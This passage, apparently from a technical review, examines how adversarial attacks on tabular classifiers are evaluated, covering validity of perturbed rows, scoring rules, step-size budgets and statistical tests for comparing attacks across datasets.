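When Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA against RLN on CTU with the usual 100 rounds of search, robust accuracy was 94.0%. It fell to 24.1% with 200 rounds and to 0.0% with 1,000. The model, constraints and epsilon were the same throughout, so the 94.0% mainly reflected how soon the search stopped.

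Robust accuracy that rises with epsilon is another sign of a failing attack. Any change within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a larger epsilon cannot make a model more robust. When Simonetto and colleagues raised epsilon from 1 to 5, however, robust accuracy under CAA rose in five of the 20 settings. On LCLD, it rose from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial rows that account for about ten points of the 48.9%. A possible reason, given in the paper's list of limitations, is that a large epsilon can lead the attack to invalid rows if boundaries and relations are inconsistent with each other. Running an attack at several values of epsilon is an easy way to look for such failures, but the attack may still miss adversarial rows even when robust accuracy falls as expected.

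Gradient attacks can also all fail on the same model. Yadav and colleagues give an example from image data, a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters that approximates a kernel machine with random features. At an epsilon of 20/255, its accuracy was 81.08% under PGD but only 8.55% under a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. They explain that some of the random features have very high frequencies, which makes the exact gradient a poor guide. Agreement between several gradient attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because they may all be following the same misleading gradient.

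Every attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to it and comes from the strongest attack. This reasoning holds only if each counted success is genuine. In the URL example, the 3.6% obtained by ignoring validity is not an upper bound, because some of the 73 addresses with invalid outputs may have no valid adversarial version. The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10.9%.

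### Dropping the invalid rows

For their tabular experiments, Yadav and colleagues use CaFA, an attack that infers constraints from the data instead of from rules written by experts. CaFA first perturbs each row, then uses a solver to move any row that violates the constraints to a nearby point that satisfies them. After each stage, they report accuracy only for the rows that satisfy the constraints at that stage.

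There is a reasonable case for dropping rows that break a constraint inferred from data. The constraint may be wrong, in which case breaking it doesn't show whether the attack succeeded or failed. Dropping the row treats it as missing data.

Dropping invalid rows lets the attack influence which rows count. Suppose an attack on the 936 correctly classified phishing addresses finds 10 valid adversarial rows and returns invalid rows for the other 926. Under the rule of Simonetto and colleagues, robust accuracy is 92.6%, which fairly describes a weak attack. If the invalid rows are dropped, only 74 remain: the 10 successes and the 64 addresses that the model misclassified from the start. Robust accuracy is then zero, and the attack looks perfect. An attack therefore scores better by breaking the constraints on a difficult row than by returning a valid row that the model still classifies correctly.

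A changing denominator may have affected some of the published results. On a bank marketing dataset, one kernel machine classified 89.7% of rows correctly before the attack and 91.9% after CaFA's first stage at the largest epsilon. A neural network's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.3% at the smallest epsilon. If all the rows that a model originally got wrong had stayed in the total as errors, accuracy could not have risen, even if other rows were dropped. So either some of the original errors became non-compliant and were dropped, or the perturbation turned some of them into correct answers. The table doesn't include the number of compliant rows, so it isn't enough to determine which happened.

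After the solver stage, every figure is below clean accuracy, but each model still has its own set of compliant rows. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the network on the phishing and bank data and less robust on Adult. The gap on Adult is wide (60.0% for the network against 40.0% and 30.4% for the two kernel machines at the largest epsilon), so it may well remain if all three models are scored on the same rows. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. On the phishing data at the same epsilon, the network scores 31.5% and one of the kernel machines 32.2%, and a modest difference in the number of compliant rows could reverse their order.

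### Ignoring validity and measuring how noticeable the change is

*TabAttackBench* counts an attack as successful whenever the model misclassifies its output. In the URL example, that gives 900 successes out of 936 attacked rows, or 96.2%. The printed formula averages over all the rows in the dataset, including those the model already gets wrong, which would give 96.4%. Under that formula, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 36% on one of the benchmark's datasets, because logistic regression classifies only 63.7% of its rows correctly.

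To complement the success rate, the benchmark has four measures of imperceptibility, and a lower value is better on each:

- Proximity is the average distance between the original and attacked rows.
- Sparsity is the number of features changed.
- Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features usually vary together, and gives the share of attacked rows that exceed a threshold for outliers.
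- Sensitivity divides the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation, so it is high when an attack moves a feature that normally hardly varies.

These measures are useful, but they cannot replace a test of validity. Deviation comes closest. If loan amounts and instalments usually rise together, raising the amount alone gives a larger Mahalanobis distance than raising both. But the distance grows gradually, so an invalid loan whose instalment is only slightly wrong still gets a low value.

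*TabAttackBench* also combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score by replacing each value x with ln(x + 1) and taking a harmonic mean with equal weights. A harmonic mean is sensitive to low values, and low values are good here, so one excellent value can hide three poor ones. For example, an attack with transformed values of 0.01, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores about 0.04, while an attack with 0.2 on all four scores 0.2. The first attack gets a much better score even though it is three times as noticeable on three of the four measures. The paper's stated reason for using the harmonic mean is that its sensitivity to low values will reveal a deficiency in any one measure, but this would be right only if low values were bad.

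An attack that leaves every row unchanged is perfectly imperceptible. *TabAttackBench* therefore plots the imperceptibility score against the success rate. One group of results from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, falls in the region for attacks that are imperceptible but ineffective. Calculating imperceptibility only for successful rows would be safer. Even then, two attacks may succeed on different rows, and one that succeeds only on the easy ones will tend to need smaller changes.

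### Discounting successes by distance

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, take a middle course. Their open-source tool, AURORA, gives full credit to successes near the original and partial credit to those further away. It adds the distance over numerical features to the number of changed category columns and compares the total with a threshold T:

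T = 2 × number of categorical features + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

The factor of 2 is there because each category has its own column, so switching from one category to another changes two columns. If x is the amount by which the distance exceeds T, the weight is

1 if x = 0

1 − 0.9x / T if 0 < x ≤ T

T / (20(x − T/2)) if x > T

The weight is therefore 1 up to a distance of T and 0.1 at 2T. Beyond 2T it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

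Silva and colleagues tested this on a model built from decision trees that classifies network traffic using four features. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack designed for images, moved all 737 targeted rows into the class the attacker wanted. But its distance was 145.6, compared with a threshold of 4.02, and many of its rows had values in the hundreds of thousands in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The weight of about 0.0014 reduces the success rate from 100% to 0.14%.

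AURORA is good at catching this kind of nonsense but less strict about subtler violations. Its validity checks cover only the coding of categories, not relations between numerical features, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work. The extra penalty for an invalid row applies only when the distance already exceeds T, so an impossible row close to its original is not penalized. The published rates are also consistent with a single weight for each attack, calculated from its median distance. If so, an attack that keeps just over half of its rows close to the originals is not penalized for the others, however far away they are.

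The tool also gives each model a robustness score:

score = 100 − (discounted targeted success + discounted change rate + deterioration) / 3

The change rate is the share of predictions that the attack alters. Deterioration is the loss of accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the attack success rate s/c without the validity test, and it is not discounted. The traffic model scored 13 in the worst case with attacks adapted to tables, and 73 with the original image attacks. Deterioration accounts for nearly all of the 27 points lost with the image attacks, because the discount had reduced the other two parts to almost nothing. Silva and colleagues rightly warn that the score of 73 is an example of an unsuitable test making a weak model look robust.

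The worst-case score takes the strongest attack for each part, which gives the tightest bound. A second, standard score averages over all the attacks, and came to 65 for the adapted ones. One of those attacks broke nothing, and leaving it out would lower the score to about 54. Adding attacks that don't work can therefore inflate a model's average, which reflects the set of attacks as much as the model.

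### When only one class counts

Because the attacks target only rows of the critical class, clean accuracy here is recall, the share of critical rows that the model classifies correctly. It does not account for false alarms.

A model that labels every row as critical therefore has 100% clean accuracy, and also 100% robust accuracy because no change to a row can alter its prediction. On CTU, such a model would flag all the legitimate traffic, which is 99.3% of the data. A model that never predicts the critical class scores 0% before and after the attack, although its ordinary accuracy over all of CTU would be 99.3%. Less extreme models raise the same problem. If a bank lowers the probability at which its model rejects a loan, bad applicants find it harder to get approved and robust accuracy rises, but the bank also rejects more people who would have repaid.

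Some results in Simonetto and colleagues' tests of extra defences may be cases of this. They trained models on adversarial examples, sometimes adding rows that mix existing ones (Cutmix) or synthetic rows from a generative model (CT-GAN), and then attacked the models with CAA. With CT-GAN, robust accuracy was 100.0% for TabNet and VIME on CTU and for RLN, TabNet and VIME on WIDS.

The table of these results omits clean accuracy, but robust accuracy cannot exceed it, so these five models must have caught essentially every critical row before the attack too. On WIDS that would be a large improvement, because the same three architectures identified between 72.3% and 79.7% of the patients who died when trained normally. The defence may have worked extremely well, or the models may have learned to predict death for almost everyone. Their accuracy on patients who survived would distinguish the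 two explanations.

A robust accuracy of zero is ambiguous in a different way. TabNet on LCLD scores 0.0% under all three defences. For adversarial training alone, a separate table shows that its clean accuracy is also 0.0%, so the model missed every bad loan before CAA attacked it. TabNet on CTU with Cutmix also has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, but the published figures fit two explanations. The model may have failed before the attack, or CAA may have broken every row it classified correctly. With adversarial training alone, TabNet's clean accuracy on CTU was only 0.2%. With standard training it was 96.1%, and CAA broke all the correctly classified rows.

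One-class scoring is less of a problem when comparing attacks, because every attack faces the same model and the same rows. If the model gives every row the same answer, the attacks tie, and the result doesn't show which is stronger. The problem is more serious when researchers rank models or defences, as Simonetto and colleagues later did for more than 200 models in *TabularBench*. Such a ranking needs to include the false-alarm rate alongside robust accuracy, with both measured at the same decision threshold.

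## Results across datasets and architectures

Simonetto and colleagues ran LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD in all 20 settings, with the same success test and an epsilon of 0.5. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | none (clean) | 93.6 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
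| URL | LowProFool | 93.6 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| URL | CPGD | 91.9 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 88.5 |
| URL | CAPGD | 10.9 | 12.6 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 19.3 |
| LCLD | none (clean) | 69.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| LCLD | LowProFool | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| LCLD | CPGD | 69.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| LCLD | CAPGD | 27.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 55.5 | 6.3 |
| CTU | none (clean) | 95.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
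| CTU | LowProFool | 95.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| CTU | CPGD | 95.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| CTU | CAPGD | 95.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| WIDS | none (clean) | 75.5 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| WIDS | LowProFool | 75.5 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| WIDS | CPGD | 75.2 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| WIDS | CAPGD | 48.0 | 61.8 | 51.4 | 65.1 | 10.2 |

CAPGD has the lowest robust accuracy in 15 of the 20 settings. In the other five, all on CTU, none of the three attacks has any effect. CAPGD's lead over CPGD in the 15 settings ranges from 10.9 points, for STG on LCLD, to 81.0 points, for TabTransformer on URL. CAPGD's widest confidence interval is ±0.9 points, so a lucky attack seed cannot explain these leads, though CPGD's step-size settings might explain part of them.

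CPGD beats LowProFool in nine settings, loses in one and ties in ten, but neither attack lowers accuracy much. CPGD's largest drop in accuracy is 4.9 points, for TabNet on URL, and three of its nine wins are by 0.3 points or less. LowProFool lowers accuracy only for TabTransformer on LCLD, by 0.3 points, which is also its only win over CPGD.

Averaged over the 20 settings, clean accuracy is 83.4%. Robust accuracy is 83.4% under LowProFool, 82.6% under CPGD and 49.0% under CAPGD. Few models are close to the CAPGD average. Eight settings fall below 28%, seven lie between 48% and 73%, and the five on CTU stay above 95%. This average also depends on the choice of datasets. It is 33.3% without CTU, and adding a second dataset with the same results as CTU would raise it to 58.4%.

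Results vary widely between architectures, even on one dataset. On URL, CAPGD cuts TabTransformer's accuracy to 10.9% but STG's only to 72.6%, although the two models' accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other before the attack. STG is also the hardest model to attack on LCLD and WIDS. Across these three datasets, CAPGD succeeds on 16% to 22% of the rows that STG classifies correctly, compared with 79% to 91% for TabNet. STG's gates may leave CAPGD with fewer useful features to change, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

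RLN's rank among the five architectures, by contrast, changes with the dataset. It is the easiest to break on LCLD, where CAPGD reduces its accuracy to 0.2%, and the second hardest on WIDS, where RLN keeps 61.8%. Neither the dataset nor the architecture alone predicts how well CAPGD will do.

### The tie on CTU

Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CTU's 360 relations were stopping the gradient attacks. To check, they sorted the relations into four groups:

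- one equality over 90 features, which requires two sums to give the same total number of packets sent
- a similar equality over 90 features for packets received
- 34 ratio limits, which allow at most 1,500 bytes per packet
- 324 inequalities of the form A ≤ B, between statistics such as the minimum, maximum and sum for each port and direction of traffic

They then ran CAPGD with only one group in force at a time, and with random samples of the inequalities, averaging over five samples of each size. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent:

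| Relations in force | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 360 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| equality for packets sent | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| equality for packets received | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| 34 ratio limits | 75.3 | 95.3 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| all 324 inequalities | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| 50% of the inequalities | 94.9 | 95.3 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
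| 25% of the inequalities | 93.4 | 95.3 | 59.9 | 95.3 | 37.8 |
| 10% of the inequalities | 85.2 | 95.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 11.3 |

A single equality reduces CAPGD's successes to zero, probably because its repair operator can only set a single feature equal to an expression. These equalities have a sum on each side, so CAPGD has to satisfy them through the penalty alone, which almost never makes the two sums exactly equal. Rewriting the rule with one packet count alone on one side might let the operator repair it, provided the attacker may change that count. Simonetto and colleagues don't report trying this.

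The equalities also explain why CAPGD still had no success when the researchers removed one group of constraints at a time and kept the other three. At least one equality was still in force each time. Removing both equalities together would have been more informative, although the 324 inequalities might well have blocked the attack without them. With only those inequalities in force, CAPGD lowered RLN's accuracy by just 0.6 points and TabNet's by 0.8.

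Each inequality is easy to satisfy on its own, but there are many of them. Suppose an attack had an independent 5% chance of breaking each one. It would satisfy every inequality in a 10% sample (about 32) 19% of the time, but all 324 less than once in ten million attempts. Real violations are not independent, but robust accuracy for TabNet and VIME also rises steeply as the sample grows. The 34 ratio limits hinder CAPGD slightly less than a similar number of inequalities. They are presumably the 34 relations that the 2021 and 2024 papers classify differently, since multiplying both sides by the number of packets makes a non-linear ratio limit linear.

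The paper's discussion mentions gains under the ratio limits only for VIME and TabNet, but its table also shows falls of 22.5 points for RLN and 1.0 for TabTransformer. The figures quoted in the discussion for 50% and 10% of the inequalities, 84.5% and 43.0%, are for TabNet alone.

STG's robust accuracy is 95.3% in every row of the table, so there is no variation for the relations to explain. TabTransformer's robust accuracy hardly changes either. These models may be robust at this epsilon, or their gradients may be a poor guide for the attacks. The experiment doesn't include a run without the relations enforced, which would help to separate the effect of the constraints from that of the model.

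Valid adversarial rows exist for the other three models. The search attack MOEVA, with all 360 relations in force, reduces TabNet's accuracy on CTU to 0.0%, VIME's to 40.8% and RLN's to 94.0%. All three gradient attacks missed these rows. Their tie therefore doesn't show which is stronger, since returning every row unchanged would have produced the same result. CAPGD does find adversarial rows when most of the inequalities are removed, so running CPGD and LowProFool under the same reduced rules would allow a meaningful comparison.

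### Another test on the loan data

There are few independent results for these attacks, but *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) provides some for LCLD. It introduces CARDIFF, which alternates PGD steps with a diffusion model. The diffusion model is a generative network that pulls an altered row back towards the training data, while further gradient steps reduce constraint violations. The paper compares four attacks on robust accuracy and on the sum of squared violations of six relations.

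| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CAPGD again beats CPGD, by 20.6 points. Plain PGD also beats CPGD, even though PGD found no valid rows in the 2021 loan experiment. This suggests that the test counts invalid rows as successes. If so, the table ranks the attacks by how well they fool the model and does not show how many usable loan applications they produce.

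The violation column isn't enough to rank the four attacks under the stricter rule. CAPGD's average of 157.8 could mean that nearly all its rows are badly invalid, in which case it would be close to useless under that rule. But the average would be the same if half its rows were valid and the other half averaged 315.6, and CAPGD might then still be the strongest of the four. CARDIFF's low average doesn't guarantee valid rows either, because even a small violation of an exact equality makes a row invalid. The ranking depends on the share of each attack's rows that are both valid and misclassified.

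### From many results to one verdict

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, examined methods for comparing learning algorithms across several datasets. The same methods work for attacks if robust accuracy or attack success rate replaces the classifier's score. Demšar advises against comparing plain averages, because scores on different datasets may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh all the others.

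The simplest alternative is to count the datasets each attack wins. This avoids both problems but treats a win by 0.1 points the same as a win by 80. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the differences between two attacks by size, ignoring their sign, with the smallest ranked 1. It then adds the ranks for the datasets each attack won and checks whether the two sums differ by more than chance would explain. Larger differences count for more, but a single very large one cannot dominate the result.

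Results from Nishad and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. Their gradient attack, CAPx, penalises broken constraints as CPGD does, but it gives each constraint its own weight and keeps raising that weight while the constraint remains broken. They compared it with MOEVA on loans, network intrusions (IDS), traffic from medical devices (IoMT), water treatment (SWaT) and water distribution (WADI). These are the success rates from the larger of their two computing budgets:

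| Dataset | CAPx (%) | MOEVA (%) | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 56.6 | 69.4 | −12.8 | 5 |
| IDS | 94.4 | 95.6 | −1.2 | 4 |
| IoMT | 97.4 | 97.0 | +0.4 | 1.5 |
| SWaT | 90.4 | 90.0 | +0.4 | 1.5 |
| WADI | 28.8 | 28.0 | +0.8 | 3 |

With the larger budget, CAPx wins on three datasets and MOEVA on two, but MOEVA has the higher average success rate, 76.0% to 73.5%. The rank sums also favour MOEVA, by 9 to 6, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 75% of the time. The most useful summary is that the two attacks are practically equal on four datasets and MOEVA is clearly better on the loan dataset. With the smaller budget, CAPx leads on all five datasets, including by 45.2% to 19.4% on the loans.

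For three or more attacks, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the attacks on each dataset from best to worst, with tied attacks sharing the average rank, and tests whether their mean ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, follow-up tests can be used to look for the pairs that differ. Testing every pair makes a false alarm more likely, so each difference requires stronger evidence. Researchers who only want to show that a new attack beats the old ones should therefore compare it with each of them, but not the old ones with each other. When every pair matters, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) offers more powerful procedures.

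### Twenty settings or four datasets

All these tests need a count of independent results, and the main comparison could supply either 20 or 4. The sign test, the formal version of counting wins, shows how much depends on this. If two attacks were equally strong, each would win any given contest with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The chance that either of them wins all n contests is then

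p = 2 / 2ⁿ

CAPGD beats CPGD in all 15 settings where they don't tie, which gives p = 2 / 32,768, or about 0.00006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

But the 15 settings aren't independent. The five models trained on URL share the same addresses, features and 14 relations, so an attack that handles those relations well has an advantage against all five. CAPGD wins all five settings on each of URL, LCLD and WIDS and ties all five on CTU, so the outcome on each dataset is the same for every architecture. Because settings that share a dataset are dependent, Demšar uses the number of datasets as the sample size. Counted this way, CAPGD has three wins and a tie. Excluding the tie, p = 2 / 8 = 0.25.

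The Friedman test for all three attacks gives a similar contrast. Over the 20 settings, the mean ranks are 1.25 for CAPGD, 2.18 for CPGD and 2.58 for LowProFool, and p is below 0.001. Averaging over the five architectures first and then ranking the attacks on each dataset gives mean ranks of 1.25, 2.25 and 2.50, with an exact p of 0.19.

A p of 0.25 does not mean that CAPGD's lead of 81 points on URL might be a fluke. For the models and rows in the experiment, CAPGD is plainly the stronger attack as configured. The test addresses a different claim, that CAPGD would also win on datasets nobody has tried, and four datasets are too few to support that claim statistically. Even four wins out of four would give p = 0.125, and five out of five 0.0625. It takes six datasets, all won by the same attack, to get below 0.05. (Demšar's printed table of critical values accepts five out of five, because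 it is labelled as two-tailed but contains values for a one-tailed test. It is safer to calculate p directly.)

How ties are handled can also determine whether a difference is significant. Demšar treats a tie as evidence that two methods are equal and splits ties evenly between them. CPGD has nine wins, one loss and ten ties against LowProFool, so splitting the ties gives it 14 wins out of 20 (p = 0.12), which is above the significance threshold. Dropping the ties leaves nine wins out of ten (p = 0.02), which is below it. Both p-values exaggerate the evidence because they are calculated as if the settings were independent.

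Splitting ties makes sense when two classifiers are equally accurate. But in all ten of these ties, neither attack lowered accuracy, which isn't evidence that the attacks are equally strong. It is better to leave such ties out of the test and report how many there were.

Small wins, such as CPGD's lead of 0.1 points for STG on WIDS, should still be counted. Demšar argues against counting only wins that are significant on their own. If one method beat another on a thousand datasets, always by an insignificant margin, luck would be a very poor explanation for the whole series.

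### Image attacks on 11 datasets

*TabAttackBench* covers many more datasets, 11 in all, although two are the red and white halves of one collection of wine data. Its five attacks come from image research, which is common for tabular attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 gradient attacks on tables adapt image methods. Three of the benchmark's attacks are closely related: the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several small steps, and PGD, which here adds a random starting point. The other two are DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The benchmark describes LowProFool and CAPGD but does not test them.

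The benchmark attacks four models: logistic regression, a plain neural network, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, which is similar to TabTransformer but also applies attention to numerical features. This gives 44 combinations of dataset and model. For each one, the benchmark plots the attack success rate as epsilon rises to 1, with random noise as a baseline.

The order of the attacks changes from one dataset to another:

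| Datasets | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult, Compas | FGSM, BIM and PGD are clearly ahead of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner |
| Electricity | all five do well, and even Carlini–Wagner comes close to 100% on three of the four models |
| Higgs, house_16H, phoneme, MiniBooNE | FGSM, BIM and PGD are almost indistinguishable |
| BreastCancer | PGD is ahead on the two transformers |
| red and white wine | FGSM, BIM and PGD succeed at a smaller epsilon, and DeepFool catches up at a larger one |

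Electricity has the opposite problem to CTU, because every attack breaks nearly every row and the dataset is too easy to show which attack is stronger. BreastCancer has only 114 test rows, so a single row shifts the result by 0.9 percentage points. Carlini–Wagner is the least predictable of the five attacks. On some numerical datasets it barely beats random noise, and on others it performs about as well as the best attacks.

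FGSM, BIM and PGD lead partly because their epsilon is measured differently. For these attacks, epsilon limits the largest change to any one feature, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner use the L2 norm. The wine data have 11 features, so an attack that changes each by 0.3 moves the row an L2 distance of 0.3 × √11, or about 1.0. FGSM's success rate on the red wine data levels off at an epsilon of 0.3, and DeepFool's at 0.5. In L2 distance, DeepFool therefore needs about half as large a budget as FGSM on the red wine data, although *TabAttackBench* concludes that DeepFool needs a much larger budget on the wine data.

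Constraints, which the benchmark ignores, would change the order again. On Adult and Compas, PGD alters about half of the category columns in every model, while BIM leaves them almost unchanged in the neural networks. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation for this than its projection, which is the benchmark's explanation. Most category columns hold a 0. Random noise pushes about half of these below 0, where clipping resets them to 0, and leaves the other half at a fraction. The test that Simonetto and colleagues use would reject a row that is 0.17 married and 0.08 divorced, because no person could have those values.

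*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models pretrained to classify rows from unfamiliar tables, includes a noise baseline that the main comparison lacks. The baseline draws random changes from the same epsilon range as the study's attack and applies the same limits to each feature, so the gap between the two measures what the attack gains by choosing its direction. This control would be useful for CAPGD, because one of its two runs starts from a random point and some of its successes might need little help from the gradient. The study's attack uses momentum and adaptive steps from CAPGD but omits the repair of constraints. The paper warns that the attack isn't a faithful reproduction of CAPGD, so its results shouldn't be counted among CAPGD's wins and losses.

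Against FT-Transformer, BIM's success rate unexpectedly fell at large values of epsilon on five datasets. On MiniBooNE it dropped from 100% to about 40%, and on BreastCancer from about 35% to almost zero. The declines disappeared when the researchers reduced BIM's step-size parameter from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. (The benchmark's description of its set-up gives a different original step size, a tenth of epsilon.) Ranking the attacks from the first set of curves would have penalized BIM for a badly chosen step size.

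## Whether the attacks had comparable budgets and settings

A poorly chosen step size made BIM look weak on MiniBooNE, and a poor step size may also partly explain why CPGD did worse than CAPGD. Simonetto and colleagues reused settings from the papers that introduced LowProFool and CPGD instead of tuning these attacks to their four datasets. As a result, LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD ran with very different budgets.

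| | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | original row | original row | original row, then a random point |
| Iterations from each start | 20,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size | 0.001 | starts at 0.1ε, shrinks on a fixed schedule | starts at 2ε, halves when progress stalls |
| Row returned | misclassified row with the smallest weighted distance | last row | row with the highest penalised loss |
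| Passes through the model | about 40,000 | about 20 | about 42 |

The counts in the last row of the table follow from the algorithms as printed. Every iteration needs one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. CAPGD needs one more forward pass in each run to score its final row.

LowProFool had nearly a thousand times as many passes as CAPGD and still almost never succeeded, so a lack of compute cannot explain its failure. Its trade-off factor of 8.5 might partly explain it. That value comes from LowProFool's original experiments, which enforced neither epsilon nor the relations, and Simonetto and colleagues report no run with a different value.

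CPGD had about half as many passes as CAPGD, which is a modest handicap. Its step sizes are a bigger concern.

### How far CPGD can move

For a run of N iterations, the published schedule sets the size of the step after k updates to

η(k) = ε · 10^(−1 − ⌊k / ⌊N/7⌋⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a long run, the step size stays constant for about a seventh of the iterations and then shrinks tenfold. With only 10 iterations, ⌊10/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold after every single update. The steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on, and all ten together add up to about 0.11ε.

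If each gradient has length 1, CPGD can therefore move a row at most a ninth of the way to the edge of the epsilon ball, not counting any movement from the repair step. At an epsilon of 0.5, that is a distance of 0.056. CAPGD's first step alone is 18 times as long as CPGD's whole path.

| Iterations | Updates at each step size | Greatest total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.11ε |
| 20 | 2 | 0.22ε |
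| 50 | 7 | 0.78ε |
| 100 | 14 | 1.56ε |
| 1,000 | 142 | 15.8ε |

The ball is 2ε across. CPGD's formula is sensible for 1,000 iterations, because the attack could cross the ball several times and then refine the result with short steps, but with 10 iterations the attack stays close to where it started.

This calculation depends on the length of the gradient. The 2024 paper gives CPGD's update without rescaling the gradient. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, a 2023 preprint by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, divides the gradient by its length. They built CPGD by extending Torchattacks, a library of image attacks whose L2 version of PGD also divides by the length, so CPGD most likely uses a gradient of length 1. Without rescaling, CPGD could reach the edge of the ball only if some gradients were at least nine times that long. The original 2021 formula, by Simonetto and colleagues, uses the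 sign of the gradient. Taken literally, it moves every feature by the full step, so ten updates on the 63 features of URL could cover up to 0.88ε.

Short steps also cause problems with whole-number features, because the repair described in the preprint rounds each feature back towards its original value, cancelling any change smaller than one unit. Suppose ten features of a web address each count something from 0 to 20, so one unit is 0.05 of the range. If CPGD spreads its first step of 0.05 evenly over them, each moves by 0.016, and the repair resets all ten. The next step is ten times shorter, so the changes never accumulate. CAPGD's first step, once projected onto the ball, moves each feature by 0.16, which is three units after rounding.

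### A stronger CPGD in 2023

The preprint covers URL, LCLD and CTU, with three of the five architectures. In both the preprint and the later paper, neither CPGD nor CAPGD had any effect on CTU, but the CPGD results on the other two datasets are very different. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for models with standard training.

| Setting | CPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2023 | CPGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2024 |
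|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 21.8 | 19.3 | 91.9 | 10.9 |
| URL, RLN | 21.7 | 26.6 | 92.8 | 12.6 |
| URL, VIME | 54.7 | 58.2 | 90.7 | 56.3 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 58.4 | 47.7 | 69.5 | 27.1 |
| LCLD, RLN | 1.9 | 26.5 | 68.3 | 0.2 |
| LCLD, VIME | 13.7 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 2.6 |

In 2023, CPGD was the stronger attack in four of these six settings. It was also stronger on all six corresponding adversarially trained models, though by one point or less on five of them. In 2024, it was the weaker attack in all six settings in the table, by a wide margin in each.

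Both papers appear to use the same URL models and rows. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the search attack MOEVA (18.2%, 23.6% and 56.5%) match for all three architectures. The change on URL therefore almost certainly comes from CPGD's settings or code. On LCLD, clean accuracy differs by up to 1.1 points, so the models or the rows must have changed.

The published settings don't account for the difference. Both papers give CPGD ten iterations, an epsilon of 0.5 and the same step schedule. But three features of the 2023 results suggest that CPGD was not following its printed description in that experiment:

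- The results vary with the attack seed, by up to 0.6 points in the reported intervals. As printed, CPGD starts from the original row and makes no random choices, so every seed should give the same result.
- CPGD reduced TabTransformer's accuracy on URL to 21.8%. Under the printed schedule, it would have had to do so while moving rows by only about 0.056. The preprint's strongest attack, which runs CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA in turn, left 31.5% with an epsilon of 0.25, more than four times that distance.
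- Raising the number of iterations from 10 to 100 should have let CPGD move 14 times as far. Robust accuracy on URL fell only from 21.8% to 17.2% for TabTransformer, and from 54.7% to 54.6% for VIME.

The defaults in Torchattacks may explain all three observations. The library's L2 PGD starts from a random point in the ball and takes ten steps of a fixed length of 0.2, for a total distance of 2, or four times an epsilon of 0.5. Simonetto and colleagues state in the preprint that they used the library's default parameters for their gradient attacks. Those defaults may have replaced the schedule and the starting point, but neither paper confirms this.

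Whatever the cause, the 2024 results exaggerate CAPGD's advantage over the best available version of CPGD. On the three URL models, CAPGD's average lead in 2024 is 65.2 points. The lead falls to 6.1 points when the same CAPGD results are compared with CPGD's 2023 results, and CPGD does better on VIME, where it lowers robust accuracy to 54.7% and CAPGD to 56.3%. CAPGD also has two starts in that comparison, while CPGD has only one.

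CAPGD also changed between the papers. The 2023 version used a single start and returned to the best row found so far after halving the step. It reduced RLN's robust accuracy on URL to 26.6%. The 2024 version reduced it to 14.9% with only a random start and to 14.8% with only the original row as the start, so the second start does not explain most of the improvement.

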